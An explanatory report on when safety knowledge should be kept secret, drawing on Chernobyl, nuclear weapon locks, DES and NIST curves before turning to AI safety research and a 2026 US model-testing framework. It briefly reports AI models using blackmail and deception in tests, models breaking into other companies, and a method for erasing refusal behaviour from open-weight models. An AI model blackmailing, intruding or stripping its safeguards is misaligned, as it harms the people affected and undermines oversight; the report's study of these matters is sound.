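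| December 1984 | A government council approved plans to bring RBMKs closer to the safety rules | The plans ignored some of the characteristics that mattered in 1986 |

The commission found that the people in charge of RBMK plants never learned the real causes of the Leningrad accident. The Leningrad reactor had been running with well under 15 rods' worth of absorption, and the Chernobyl operators put their own reactor in the same condition a decade later. An honest account of the Leningrad accident would have given them a direct warning about that condition.

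The operators were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down. The reactor's power fell far too low, so they withdrew nearly all the control rods to raise it. When the pumps slowed during the test, more steam formed. The operators then triggered an emergency shutdown, and the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The advisory group could not be certain what started the surge, but it thought the rods had probably contributed decisively.

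Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the neglect of the 1983 tests. Engineers had measured the rod fault in the reactor that later exploded, and the chief designer told the other plants about it. The Kurchatov Institute warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. But many specialists apparently believed that the conditions needed to trigger it would never occur, and the matter lapsed. The chief designer's remedy was also too weak, since it would have let operators run the reactor with the equivalent of only three to five rods.

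According to a history quoted in *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, the country had at least thirteen serious power-reactor accidents before Chernobyl, and officials treated them as state secrets even within the industry. The IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group put more weight on poor communication and a weak safety culture than on secrecy. In a foreword to the group's Chernobyl report, INSAG-7, the IAEA's director general observed that the Soviet Union had not acted on the public lessons of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The Soviet industry might therefore have neglected the faults of the RBMK, the Chernobyl reactor design, even if everyone had known about them.

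Still, secrecy removed people who might have insisted on repairs. Until 1984 the Soviet nuclear safety regulator belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. The designers never submitted the required list of the safety rules the reactor broke, and the regulator approved the reactor anyway. The advisory group judged that an independent technical review would surely have exposed the faults. Soviet engineers were capable of making the repairs, and they announced the main ones within a month and a half of the accident.

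### What the Soviet experts left out

In August 1986 Soviet scientists told an international meeting in Vienna that operators had caused the Chernobyl accident through an extremely unlikely series of violations. They did not mention the fault in the control rods. The IAEA's advisory group found the account plausible and did not look for another. Nuclear Engineering International points out that Western nuclear spokesmen also had a reason to accept it, because they wanted to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries.

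Foreign analysts with incomplete data still took at most a little over a year to find the fault, which insiders had left uncorrected for more than two. Some analysts who worked with the Soviet data in late 1986 had difficulty reproducing the power surge from steam alone, so they looked for another mechanism and proposed that the rods had added to it. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in the autumn of 1987.

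INSAG-7 withdrew several charges against the operators. No rule had forbidden them to run the reactor at low power, and the chief engineer had authorised them to disconnect the emergency cooling system. The report still condemned them for changing the test on the spot and withdrawing so many control rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who went to prison for his part in the accident, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the revised report was still wrong about how the cooling water had behaved. He had an obvious personal interest, but he was also one of the few people who could challenge the report from experience of the plant.

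### Accident reports and nuclear weapons

American engineers who wanted to make nuclear weapons safer needed to know what happened to the weapons in plane crashes, fires and everyday handling, but the armed forces held most of that information. The journalist Eric Schlosser investigated these accidents for his book *Command and Control*. According to Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013), his research showed that secrecy often left the engineers unaware of hundreds of accidents and near-misses. Schlosser told Democracy Now! that secrecy also kept the troops who handled the weapons from learning about safety problems the designers had found.

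Government records show that some accident reports did reach Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. A Department of Energy letter lists a *Summary of Air Force Nuclear Accidents* from February 1968 with a Sandia control number, so somebody there evidently had the summary at some point. That year Sandia also set up a nuclear safety department under William Stevens, who went through the accident reports that a Pentagon agency kept. Schlosser's account is therefore most convincing for the years before 1968 and for designers outside the safety department.

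The 1961 accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, shows why engineers needed the full record of accidents. A bomber broke up in the air and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a single switch seems to have prevented one of them from exploding. The same type of switch had failed in other incidents, as the National Security Archive notes, so an engineer who knew only about Goldsboro might have wrongly concluded that it was reliable.

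In 1968 the Pentagon also set a new standard, under which the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident could be no more than one in a million, but it did not explain how to achieve this. In some older bombs, a 28-volt signal from the aircraft operated the arming switch, and a loose wire in a crash could supply the same voltage. By about 1972 Sandia's engineers had worked out a better system, which put the parts that set off the weapon behind a barrier to electrical energy. A "strong link" opens the barrier only when it receives a distinctive signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. A "weak link" is a component that the weapon needs to explode, designed to fail early in an accident, before the strong link can give way.

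The engineers made this large improvement in safety in a classified laboratory. They had a numerical target, they could test components in fires and crashes, and a separate group at Sandia checked the results. Outside critics might have suggested improvements, but a full public description of the arming system would also have helped anyone who wanted to defeat it.

The armed forces took much longer to act. The United States kept older weapons that did not meet the 1968 standard on alert until 1990, about 18 years after Sandia had a solution. A few persistent officials and engineers eventually overcame the resistance from inside the government. Replacing weapons is expensive, so publicity would not have removed the whole delay. But because of secrecy, few people outside the government knew enough to press for faster action.

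Even the history of this work was slow to become public. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) described in unclassified terms how the safety work had developed, so that later readers would understand it. The National Security Archive published it in 2022 after a freedom-of-information request. Stevens wrote that the public should understand that the risk of an accidental explosion "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

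### A strong cipher with no explanation

A closed group of cipher designers did get its safety improvement into use. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, after the NSA had persuaded IBM to shorten the cipher's key. Many people suspected that the cipher also contained a hidden weakness, because IBM would not explain how it had chosen the internal tables. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gave the reason. Coppersmith had belonged to the IBM design team, which had known since 1974 about a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis and had chosen the tables to resist it.

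DES scrambles each block of 64 binary digits, or bits, in 16 rounds. In each round it mixes in part of the key and passes the result through eight small look-up tables. Someone who tries to trace a single message through the cipher soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter at every table. Differential cryptanalysis gets around this by following two messages, a and b, at once. If ⊕ means comparing two strings of bits and marking where they differ, then combining both messages with the same key k leaves their difference unchanged:

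(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters a table, even without the key. Some output differences are more likely than others. In one DES table, a certain input difference produces the same output difference in eight of the 32 possible pairs, whereas an even spread would give two. An attacker who can link such tendencies through enough rounds can work out parts of the key.

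IBM limited the chance to eight in 32, or one in four, for every table. It also arranged the tables so that a difference had to pass through an average of at least 1.6 of them per round. The best attack has to trace 12 rounds, or about 19 tables. If the tables behave independently, the attacker's pattern would survive at most about once in 275 billion attempts. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later estimated that their attack on the full cipher would need about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choice, all encrypted on the victim's own machine, which is far too many to be practical.

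The secrecy protected the attack method rather than DES itself. After discussions with the NSA, IBM decided that explaining the tables would reveal a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and so reduce the American advantage over other countries. DES users were still protected from the attack, but anyone designing a new cipher had to work without knowing about it.

At least two designs suffered from this secrecy. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas behind differential cryptanalysis in 1988 to break a four-round version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and Sean Murphy published the method in another attack on FEAL in 1990. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir wrote that FEAL had prompted the first version of their attack and that Snefru, a hash function by Ralph Merkle, had prompted them to extend it. FEAL's designers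 might have made mistakes even if they had known of the technique, but they could not deliberately defend against an unpublished attack. The NSA may have seen a weak foreign cipher as a benefit, even though it put any company that relied on it at risk.

Coppersmith was defending his own work when he wrote that the secret lay in the cipher's "hidden strengths", but the public research supports him. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, by Biham and Shamir, describes an attack that could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer but gave no practical advantage against all 16 rounds. Tables chosen without knowledge of the attack would probably not have resisted it so well. People had distrusted a good design for 17 years by the time Coppersmith explained it in print.

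### How long distrust can last

Doubts about another American standard lasted even longer. Elliptic-curve cryptography is a public-key method whose users must agree on the numbers that define a curve. In 2000 NIST published a set of curves that now help secure much of the web. The NSA had supplied a starting number, or seed, for each curve without explanation, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts. A hash function turned each seed into one of the numbers that define its curve.

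The hash function was supposed to show that nobody had designed the curve around a secret weakness, because nobody can work backwards from a chosen curve to its seed. But the NSA could have tried huge numbers of seeds until one gave a curve it knew how to break. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how this might work if the agency could choose from about 2^70 seeds. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the suspicion was not absurd, because the NSA had put a back door in another NIST standard.

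The NSA's own staff could not explain the matter. The usual story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the exact words. Solinas died in 2023. Later that year, Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a $12,288 reward for the answer, tripled if the winner gave it to charity.

In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude found where the published seeds came from in less than half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the computer's clock time, and had nothing to do with the joke. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, came from a run that began on 16 August 1997. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reports that he confirmed the result with his own version of the program.

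This rules out the method that Bernstein and Lange described. Two years contain about 2^26 seconds, so even if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it would have had only about 2^30 choices, roughly a trillion times fewer than the method needs. The procedure produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody has found a convincing reason for the gaps, but the allowance of 16 curves more than covers them.

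Most specialists had always trusted the curves, and Valsorda thinks the doubts mainly attracted other people. The doubts still did harm. In 2005 another group published a rival set of curves based on the digits of pi and e, so that anyone could see where the numbers came from. In *A Good Day for Cryptography*, Robinson (2026), writing for the nonprofit that received the reward, says such doubt "chips away at trust" in the systems that protect the internet. The explanation was apparently missing because of poor record-keeping, so the case does not measure the effect of deliberate secrecy. But it shows that a standard can remain under suspicion for 26 years because nobody wrote down a few lines about how it was made. By the time the answer came, engineers were already preparing to replace the curves with post-quantum methods.

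### Secrets with an end date

Software developers use a much shorter form of secrecy called an embargo. Someone who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and agrees not to publish the details until the developer releases a fix or a deadline passes, often after 90 days. Without an embargo, attackers and defenders would learn of the flaw at the same time, and attackers can often move faster. The Linux and PHP projects, among many others, have used embargoes.

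Under an embargo, whoever can repair a flaw receives all the details immediately and can fix it before a set publication date. The DES designers also repaired their cipher before telling anyone else, but they set no date for disclosure. The deadline matters because a developer who faces no publicity may put off the repair, as the RBMK's chief designer did.

During an embargo, there is a risk that somebody else will find the flaw while users are still exposed. That risk was under 1 percent over 90 days in the RAND collection, but it is probably higher now, and in the PHP case attackers acted before the agreed date. Embargoes may therefore need to be shorter, but this will help only if developers can write repairs more quickly and users can install them more quickly.

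The same practice can work for mathematical flaws. Anthropic shared its July 2026 attack on HAWK with the scheme's developers before publishing it, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says*. Nobody yet depended on HAWK, so a short delay was enough. An embargo on a flaw in encryption already in use might have to last for years, and it would then start to resemble classification.

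### What a closed group can do well

A closed group is most likely to succeed when it can define the danger, test its solution and put it into use by itself. IBM's team could count how often each table produced a given difference, and it controlled the design. Sandia's engineers could define and test their solution but could not order the armed forces to adopt it. These examples may make closed work look better than it is, because governments are more willing to declassify a success than a safety problem they never fixed.

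Accident reports are essential when the danger depends on how people use the technology. The RBMK's designers understood parts of the physics better than any operator, but they never considered how the reactor would behave at low power with nearly all its control rods withdrawn. Operators could put the reactor in that condition without recognising it. Each group needed information from the other to see the whole danger, and staff at every similar plant needed the accident reports, even if they embarrassed the ministry.

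Critics are most valuable when the designers have a reason to dismiss a problem. They do not always have to be members of the public. A reviewer with a security clearance can fill this role without revealing how a weapon works, as long as the reviewer does not answer to its designers. But cleared reviewers could not have helped NTT design a stronger cipher, and the public had little reason to accept their assurances about the NSA's seeds. People who will build their own versions of a technology, or must decide whether to trust it, need the reasoning behind it as well as the finished product.

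## Can safety techniques be shared while capabilities stay secret?

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic information about locks for nuclear weapons while keeping its weapon designs secret. It later refused similar help to China and Pakistan, partly because by then it could not easily explain the locks without explaining the weapons. AI developers face the same difficulty. Some safety techniques would add almost nothing to a rival's capabilities, but others improve a model's general performance as much as its safety.

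### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The arming signals can't get through without the right code, so a thief or rogue officer can't set the weapon off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in NATO countries, where a few American soldiers often guarded bombs that allied crews would carry.

American officials wanted locks on Soviet nuclear weapons as well as their own, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe how the United States shared basic designs for these locks, called permissive action links (PALs), with the Soviet Union. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Some of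 the information was already public because John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, had spoken about the locks at a conference in Michigan in December 1962. How much any of this influenced later Soviet locks is uncertain.

In the 1990s China asked for help with such locks. The Clinton administration reportedly refused because it feared revealing too much about American warheads.

After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration considered offering the locks to Pakistan. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the administration had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, partly on helicopters and night-vision goggles, but had concluded that the law did not let it share PALs. Pakistani officials suspected that American parts in their warheads might contain a hidden "kill switch".

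### Why some transfers succeed

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared such cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) and explained them by how complex the technology was. A government can share a simple device by describing the idea, but a complex one also requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers learn by working together and can't fully write down. Experts from both sides have to meet repeatedly to transfer that skill, and each meeting may expose something sensitive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises the study as showing that sharing more complex technologies takes close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust.

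The history of permissive action links (PALs), the locks on nuclear weapons, fits this pattern. In 1962 a PAL was close to an ordinary combination lock, but later versions were part of the weapon's electronics, and an engineer could not install one without knowing the warhead's design. American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on nuclear security after the Cold War, when they could visit each other's laboratories. A similar exchange with China ended in the late 1990s amid American accusations of spying.

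Ding had only a few cases to compare, and trust is hard to separate from politics because governments that distrust each other's engineers usually have other reasons not to cooperate. In Pakistan's case, American law might have prevented the transfer even if the two sides had trusted each other completely.

Expert contact also takes years to build and can lapse quickly. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing ten years ago, but NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, reports that rivalry has since derailed official cooperation. Experts from both countries still met there in July 2026, without their governments.

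Sharing safety techniques can also make a rival more willing to deploy. A government that stores warheads apart from its missiles because it fears theft might stop once it had reliable locks. Suppose, for illustration, that a lock cuts the yearly risk from each deployed weapon by 90 percent. If the government then deploys five times as many weapons, the total risk still falls by half, but if it deploys twenty times as many, the risk doubles. The same could happen in AI if better safeguards persuaded a developer to release a more dangerous model.

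### What four AI techniques would give a rival

Training from human feedback is the clearest case of a safety technique that also improves capability. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer. The developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems follow human intentions, but it also made language models far more useful. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Learning the method would have given a rival a much better product. Every serious developer now has it, so a paper on the basic technique would reveal nothing new to them.

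Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, is harder to judge. It could help a developer detect whether a model is hiding something, but it could also help them find out why training failed and fix it, which is capability work. It can even help people remove safeguards. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in 13 open-weight chat models depended on a single pattern of internal activity, and that erasing it could make the models answer harmful requests. That method requires access to the weights, so it is more useful against open models than against models whose weights are kept secret. Nobody seems to have measured how much interpretability research has contributed to capability overall.

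Sharing tests for dangerous abilities can help a rival improve its own models. Testers want to know the most that a model can do, so they look for ways to get the best performance out of it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that one such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks, and that developers later built it into some reasoning models. A good test also lets anyone who wants a model with a dangerous ability measure progress towards it. A test of attacks on power stations may reveal how the stations work. Published tests may also enter the training data of later models and inflate their scores.

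Of all safety techniques, safeguards against misuse add the least to a rival developer's capabilities when shared. A filter that blocks questions about making pathogens does not help anyone build a smarter model, though it may make a model easier to sell. The main risk of sharing a filter is that attackers will study it to evade it. A developer can reduce that risk by sharing the general method with other developers and keeping the exact settings private.

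### Do safety scores simply track capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made a well-known attempt to measure the overlap between safety and capabilities, though it is now mostly of historical interest. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measured anything other than general capability. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

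The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores that best separated the models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means a safer model. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

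| What the safety benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Conversation quality, as graded by another model | 0.79 |
| Users' preferences between two models' answers | 0.62 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safeguards) | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
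| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half the benchmarks mostly tracked capability, and the result could depend on the choice of measure. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. One common measure of it, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, correlated at only 0.20. The Brier score combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so a model can improve its score without becoming better calibrated.

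Newer results also show that capability doesn't reliably bring safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models released in 2024 and 2025. General-knowledge scores correlated at 0.60 with success in customer-service tasks, but at only 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they roughly doubled the number of models, the jailbreak correlation rose to 0.34 and the blackmail and leaks correlation to −0.16, so neither figure is stable.

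In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), newer models were safer than their predecessors in five product families and less safe in four. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which covers human rights problems, found that GPT-6.1 Sol was far more capable than the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 but scored barely better on avoiding harm.

These studies compare models, but a government or company deciding what to keep secret has to judge techniques. A high correlation shows that capable models do well on a safety test, but not that a method for raising the safety score would make a rival's model more capable. A low correlation doesn't make a result safe to publish either. The biological-weapons benchmark has a strongly negative correlation because more capable models know more dangerous facts, and a paper that explained those facts would be harmful.

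Studies that change one model at a time give more useful evidence. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general gains in capability would predict. At least some safety techniques can therefore be separated from capability, but the review did not examine what a rival could do with them.

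### When publication helps defenders more

Rival developers read published research, but criminals and terrorists may read it too, as may the people trying to stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out when publication helps defenders more than attackers. They wrote it after OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019 for fear of misuse. Many critics of the delay had drawn their arguments from computer security, where embargoes on disclosing software flaws usually last only weeks or months.

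Attackers gain little from a publication if they would soon have found the result themselves, or if they lack the skill and equipment to use it. The readers who gain most can apply the result but could not discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Different parts of a publication help different people. A new idea is most useful to experts who almost had it, while finished code helps people who could not have written it, and model weights help those who can't afford to train the model.

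Disclosing a danger helps defenders if they did not already know about it, have the people to work on it, and can deploy an effective remedy widely and cheaply. Software flaws often meet these conditions because a developer can write a fix in weeks and send it to every user over the internet.

Other kinds of knowledge do not meet these conditions. In 2003 Matt Blaze showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opened every door. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and that would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a uranium centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

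Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because AI can exploit habits that people have good reasons to keep. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone, and a company can't easily stop its staff from relying on voices to recognise one another. Knowledge of a defence can also help attackers. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, partly to learn how to detect it. When they discarded the articles that their detector caught, it performed worse on the rest unless they retrained it on many new examples.

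Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the benefits of open science. They also wrote before AI models could write and test software on their own. These models let less skilled readers turn a paper into a working attack, which widens the Goldilocks zone. The experiments on rediscovering software flaws suggest that they also help more people find the result without the paper, which makes withholding it less effective.

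The best policy may therefore differ for rivals and criminals. A leading foreign laboratory that is a few months behind would probably find a new idea soon anyway, so publishing it gives up only a short lead. A small criminal group might never find it alone, and would gain most from finished code. A developer worried mainly about criminals could publish the idea and withhold the code.

### What rival states could share

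*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading American and Chinese AI companies. It argues that rivals often share an interest in safety research because an accident anywhere can do harm everywhere and damage trust in the whole technology. It compares them to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange safety information. It suggests that rivals can share, among other things, some methods of verification, standards for managing risk, and thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

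The contributors took part as individuals, so none of this commits their employers or governments. The main statement also exempts "sensitive intellectual property". That could cover a great deal, since a company can usually find a commercial reason to call a safety result sensitive.

Bucknall and colleagues explain in more detail what rivals can share and why. For each of four research areas, they consider whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm.

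The researchers judged verification one of the easier areas for sharing. For example, a method for proving how much computing power a country has used to train a model does not improve the model. Inspectors might still learn about a data centre's security, and a partner might hide a flaw in the tools so that it could fake compliance, a worry similar to Pakistan's fear of a kill switch. The researchers suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. Countries could also limit what inspectors see, as under the Open Skies Treaty, whose members flew over one another's territory using only approved sensors of a fixed resolution.

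Shared protocols were the other easier area, because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. Countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, for instance, or on how to protect model weights, without describing their own defences. Shared computing facilities are riskier because a partner could use them to train a harmful model. Joint testing is also riskier, but how risky depends on the subject, since a test for false or biased answers reveals much less than a test of hacking ability.

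The two groups agree less about testing than about standards. Casper and Mindermann count some risk evaluations as areas of mutual interest, while Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations one of the harder subjects. Both can be right if countries share thresholds and general testing methods but not the most dangerous test questions.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation and focus on risk-management protocols and incident reports, so that it doesn't make Chinese AI more capable while trying to make it safer. But it also stresses that earlier contact between experts helped make the PAL cooperation possible. If the two countries avoid technical subjects altogether, their engineers may not know or trust one another when they need to share something complex.

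*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses the PAL case to argue that every country has an incentive to spread solutions to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The incentive is probably real, but Ding's cases suggest it is not enough. A solution that fits in a short paper could spread like the locks of 1962. If it depended on the details of how a company trains its models, the company could not explain it fully without revealing some of its most valuable secrets.

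*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a gradual approach that suits this problem better. Governments would start by setting up secure communication channels and exchanging information, and later invest in shared research facilities. Some researchers already collaborate across borders. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

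### What would a rival gain from this result alone?

Before sharing a result, a government or company can ask what a rival would gain from it alone, given what the rival already knows and can do. The answer often differs between parts of the same result. Suppose a company has tested whether its new model can break into computer networks.

| What the company could share | What a rival would gain from it alone |
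|---|---|
| The score at which the company adds safeguards | A standard to copy, and no hacking ability |
| The model's score | Evidence that the ability is within reach, and of how far ahead the company is |
| The test tasks | A target to train towards |
| The prompts and tools that produced the best score | Better results from its own models, almost at once |
| Full records of successful break-ins | Working methods of attack, and material for training a model to repeat them |

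The company could publish its threshold, share its test tasks only with trusted evaluators, and keep the records of break-ins secret. It would also need to consider how soon the rival would have found the same thing on its own, and whether a new safeguard would lead the rival to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

Some documents would give a rival no advantage but would not make the rival safer either. For example, a company may be able to publish a description of its monitoring system without harm because nobody could rebuild the system without help from the engineers who run it. The company would then have to decide whether making the rival safer is worth letting those engineers talk to the rival's staff.

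## How much AI safety research is withheld today, and by whom?

Leading AI companies keep some of their safety research private, but nobody outside them can say how much. Most of the evidence comes from press reports and former staff, and it rarely shows whether a company suppressed a result or nobody found time to write it up. The US government is withholding a seven-page framework for testing new AI models before release. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, openly made secrecy its default in 2018.

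### What companies hold back

The best-documented restrictions are at Google DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that it had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had grown wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals. The embargo covered generative AI in general, so the report doesn't show how many safety papers it delayed. Google DeepMind still published some safety work, including a paper of more than 100 pages that spring on its approach to the risks of very capable AI.

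Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished and that it should release more. Most of the work he described was practical, such as preventing abuse of the company's products, and much of it would not lead to a paper at any company. Researchers at Anthropic have said informally that they are generally free to publish, although teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

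That effort probably explains most of what stays unpublished. Some of the other reasons are also hard to criticize. A paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers, and a method that makes a model safer may also improve a rival's product.

Commercial advantage is a more troubling motive, because a safety technique that one company keeps to itself can't protect another company's users. Self-driving cars are a close parallel. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that the companies developing them hold back crash data partly because they see safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

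Fear of bad publicity can have the same effect. In 2025 Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had used blackmail in a test, and many news stories treated this as a fault specific to Claude. Anthropic also tested 16 leading models, including other companies', and found deception and blackmail among all of them, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). A company that didn't run such a test, or kept the result private, would have avoided the headlines.

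In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nobody can tell whether those papers are most of the companies' safety research or a small part of it without knowing how many results the companies left unpublished.

Transparency scores don't measure how much safety research companies withhold. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, rates developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index, which added questions in 2025 and covered companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time. The index also includes many topics besides safety, such as training data and computing power,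 so a company could raise its score without releasing any safety research.

Some unpublished research reaches competitors. Staff at neighbouring companies talk, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. This resembles the controlled circulation that may have preserved follow-on work among wartime contractors. Academics and smaller developers are left out, and outsiders can't tell how much the companies share because the full agreement is not public.

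### Models that outsiders cannot yet study

A company can also delay safety research, even if it withholds no papers, by using a model internally before anyone else can examine it. AI Frontiers reported in August 2025 that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each stay inside the company for months before release. OpenAI, for example, had a model that performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition but did not plan to release it for months.

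Developers spend much of this time on testing and repairs, which is a good reason to wait. But a model that can do research is also valuable to its developer, and selling access gives competitors the same help. So as models improve, companies have more reason to keep the best ones to themselves for longer. AI Frontiers predicted that some important systems might never reach the public.

In the meantime, only the company's own staff and any testers it invites can look for faults. The US government may also lack access for much of this period. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, and the review lasts at most 30 days. If a company used a model internally for six months, government testers might see it only in the last month.

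Outsiders sometimes learn about a problem with an AI model because it affects someone other than the developer. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three such incidents involving its own models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Hugging Face could have announced the break-in even if OpenAI had not. If a model misbehaved only on its developer's computers, the public would depend on the developer to report it. Anthropic may have found its incidents only after it went looking, so the order of the announcements doesn't prove that it had been hiding them.

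### The unpublished federal framework

The government's testing framework began with *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order told agencies to develop a classified set of tests for how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Under the order, none of this authorises a compulsory licence.

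| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic has to withdraw them |
| 26 June | At the government's request, OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 widely, after the government approves |
| 31 July | Date on the finished framework |
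| 4 August | Officials go through the framework with selected companies |
| 1 September | A nonprofit sues for the text |
| 30 October | The government refuses to release any of it |

The order classifies the tests and the threshold at which a model becomes "covered", but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that observers had expected to see the framework's details, but a White House official said that their being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details, so other developers, researchers and American allies would have to guess at them.

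People briefed on the August meetings described some of the framework to Axios. It covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and does not clearly define which of them are advanced or dangerous enough to qualify. During the review, the models have to stay in high-security environments, with restricted employee access and detailed logs of who uses them.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the scheme. *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) sets out its case. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

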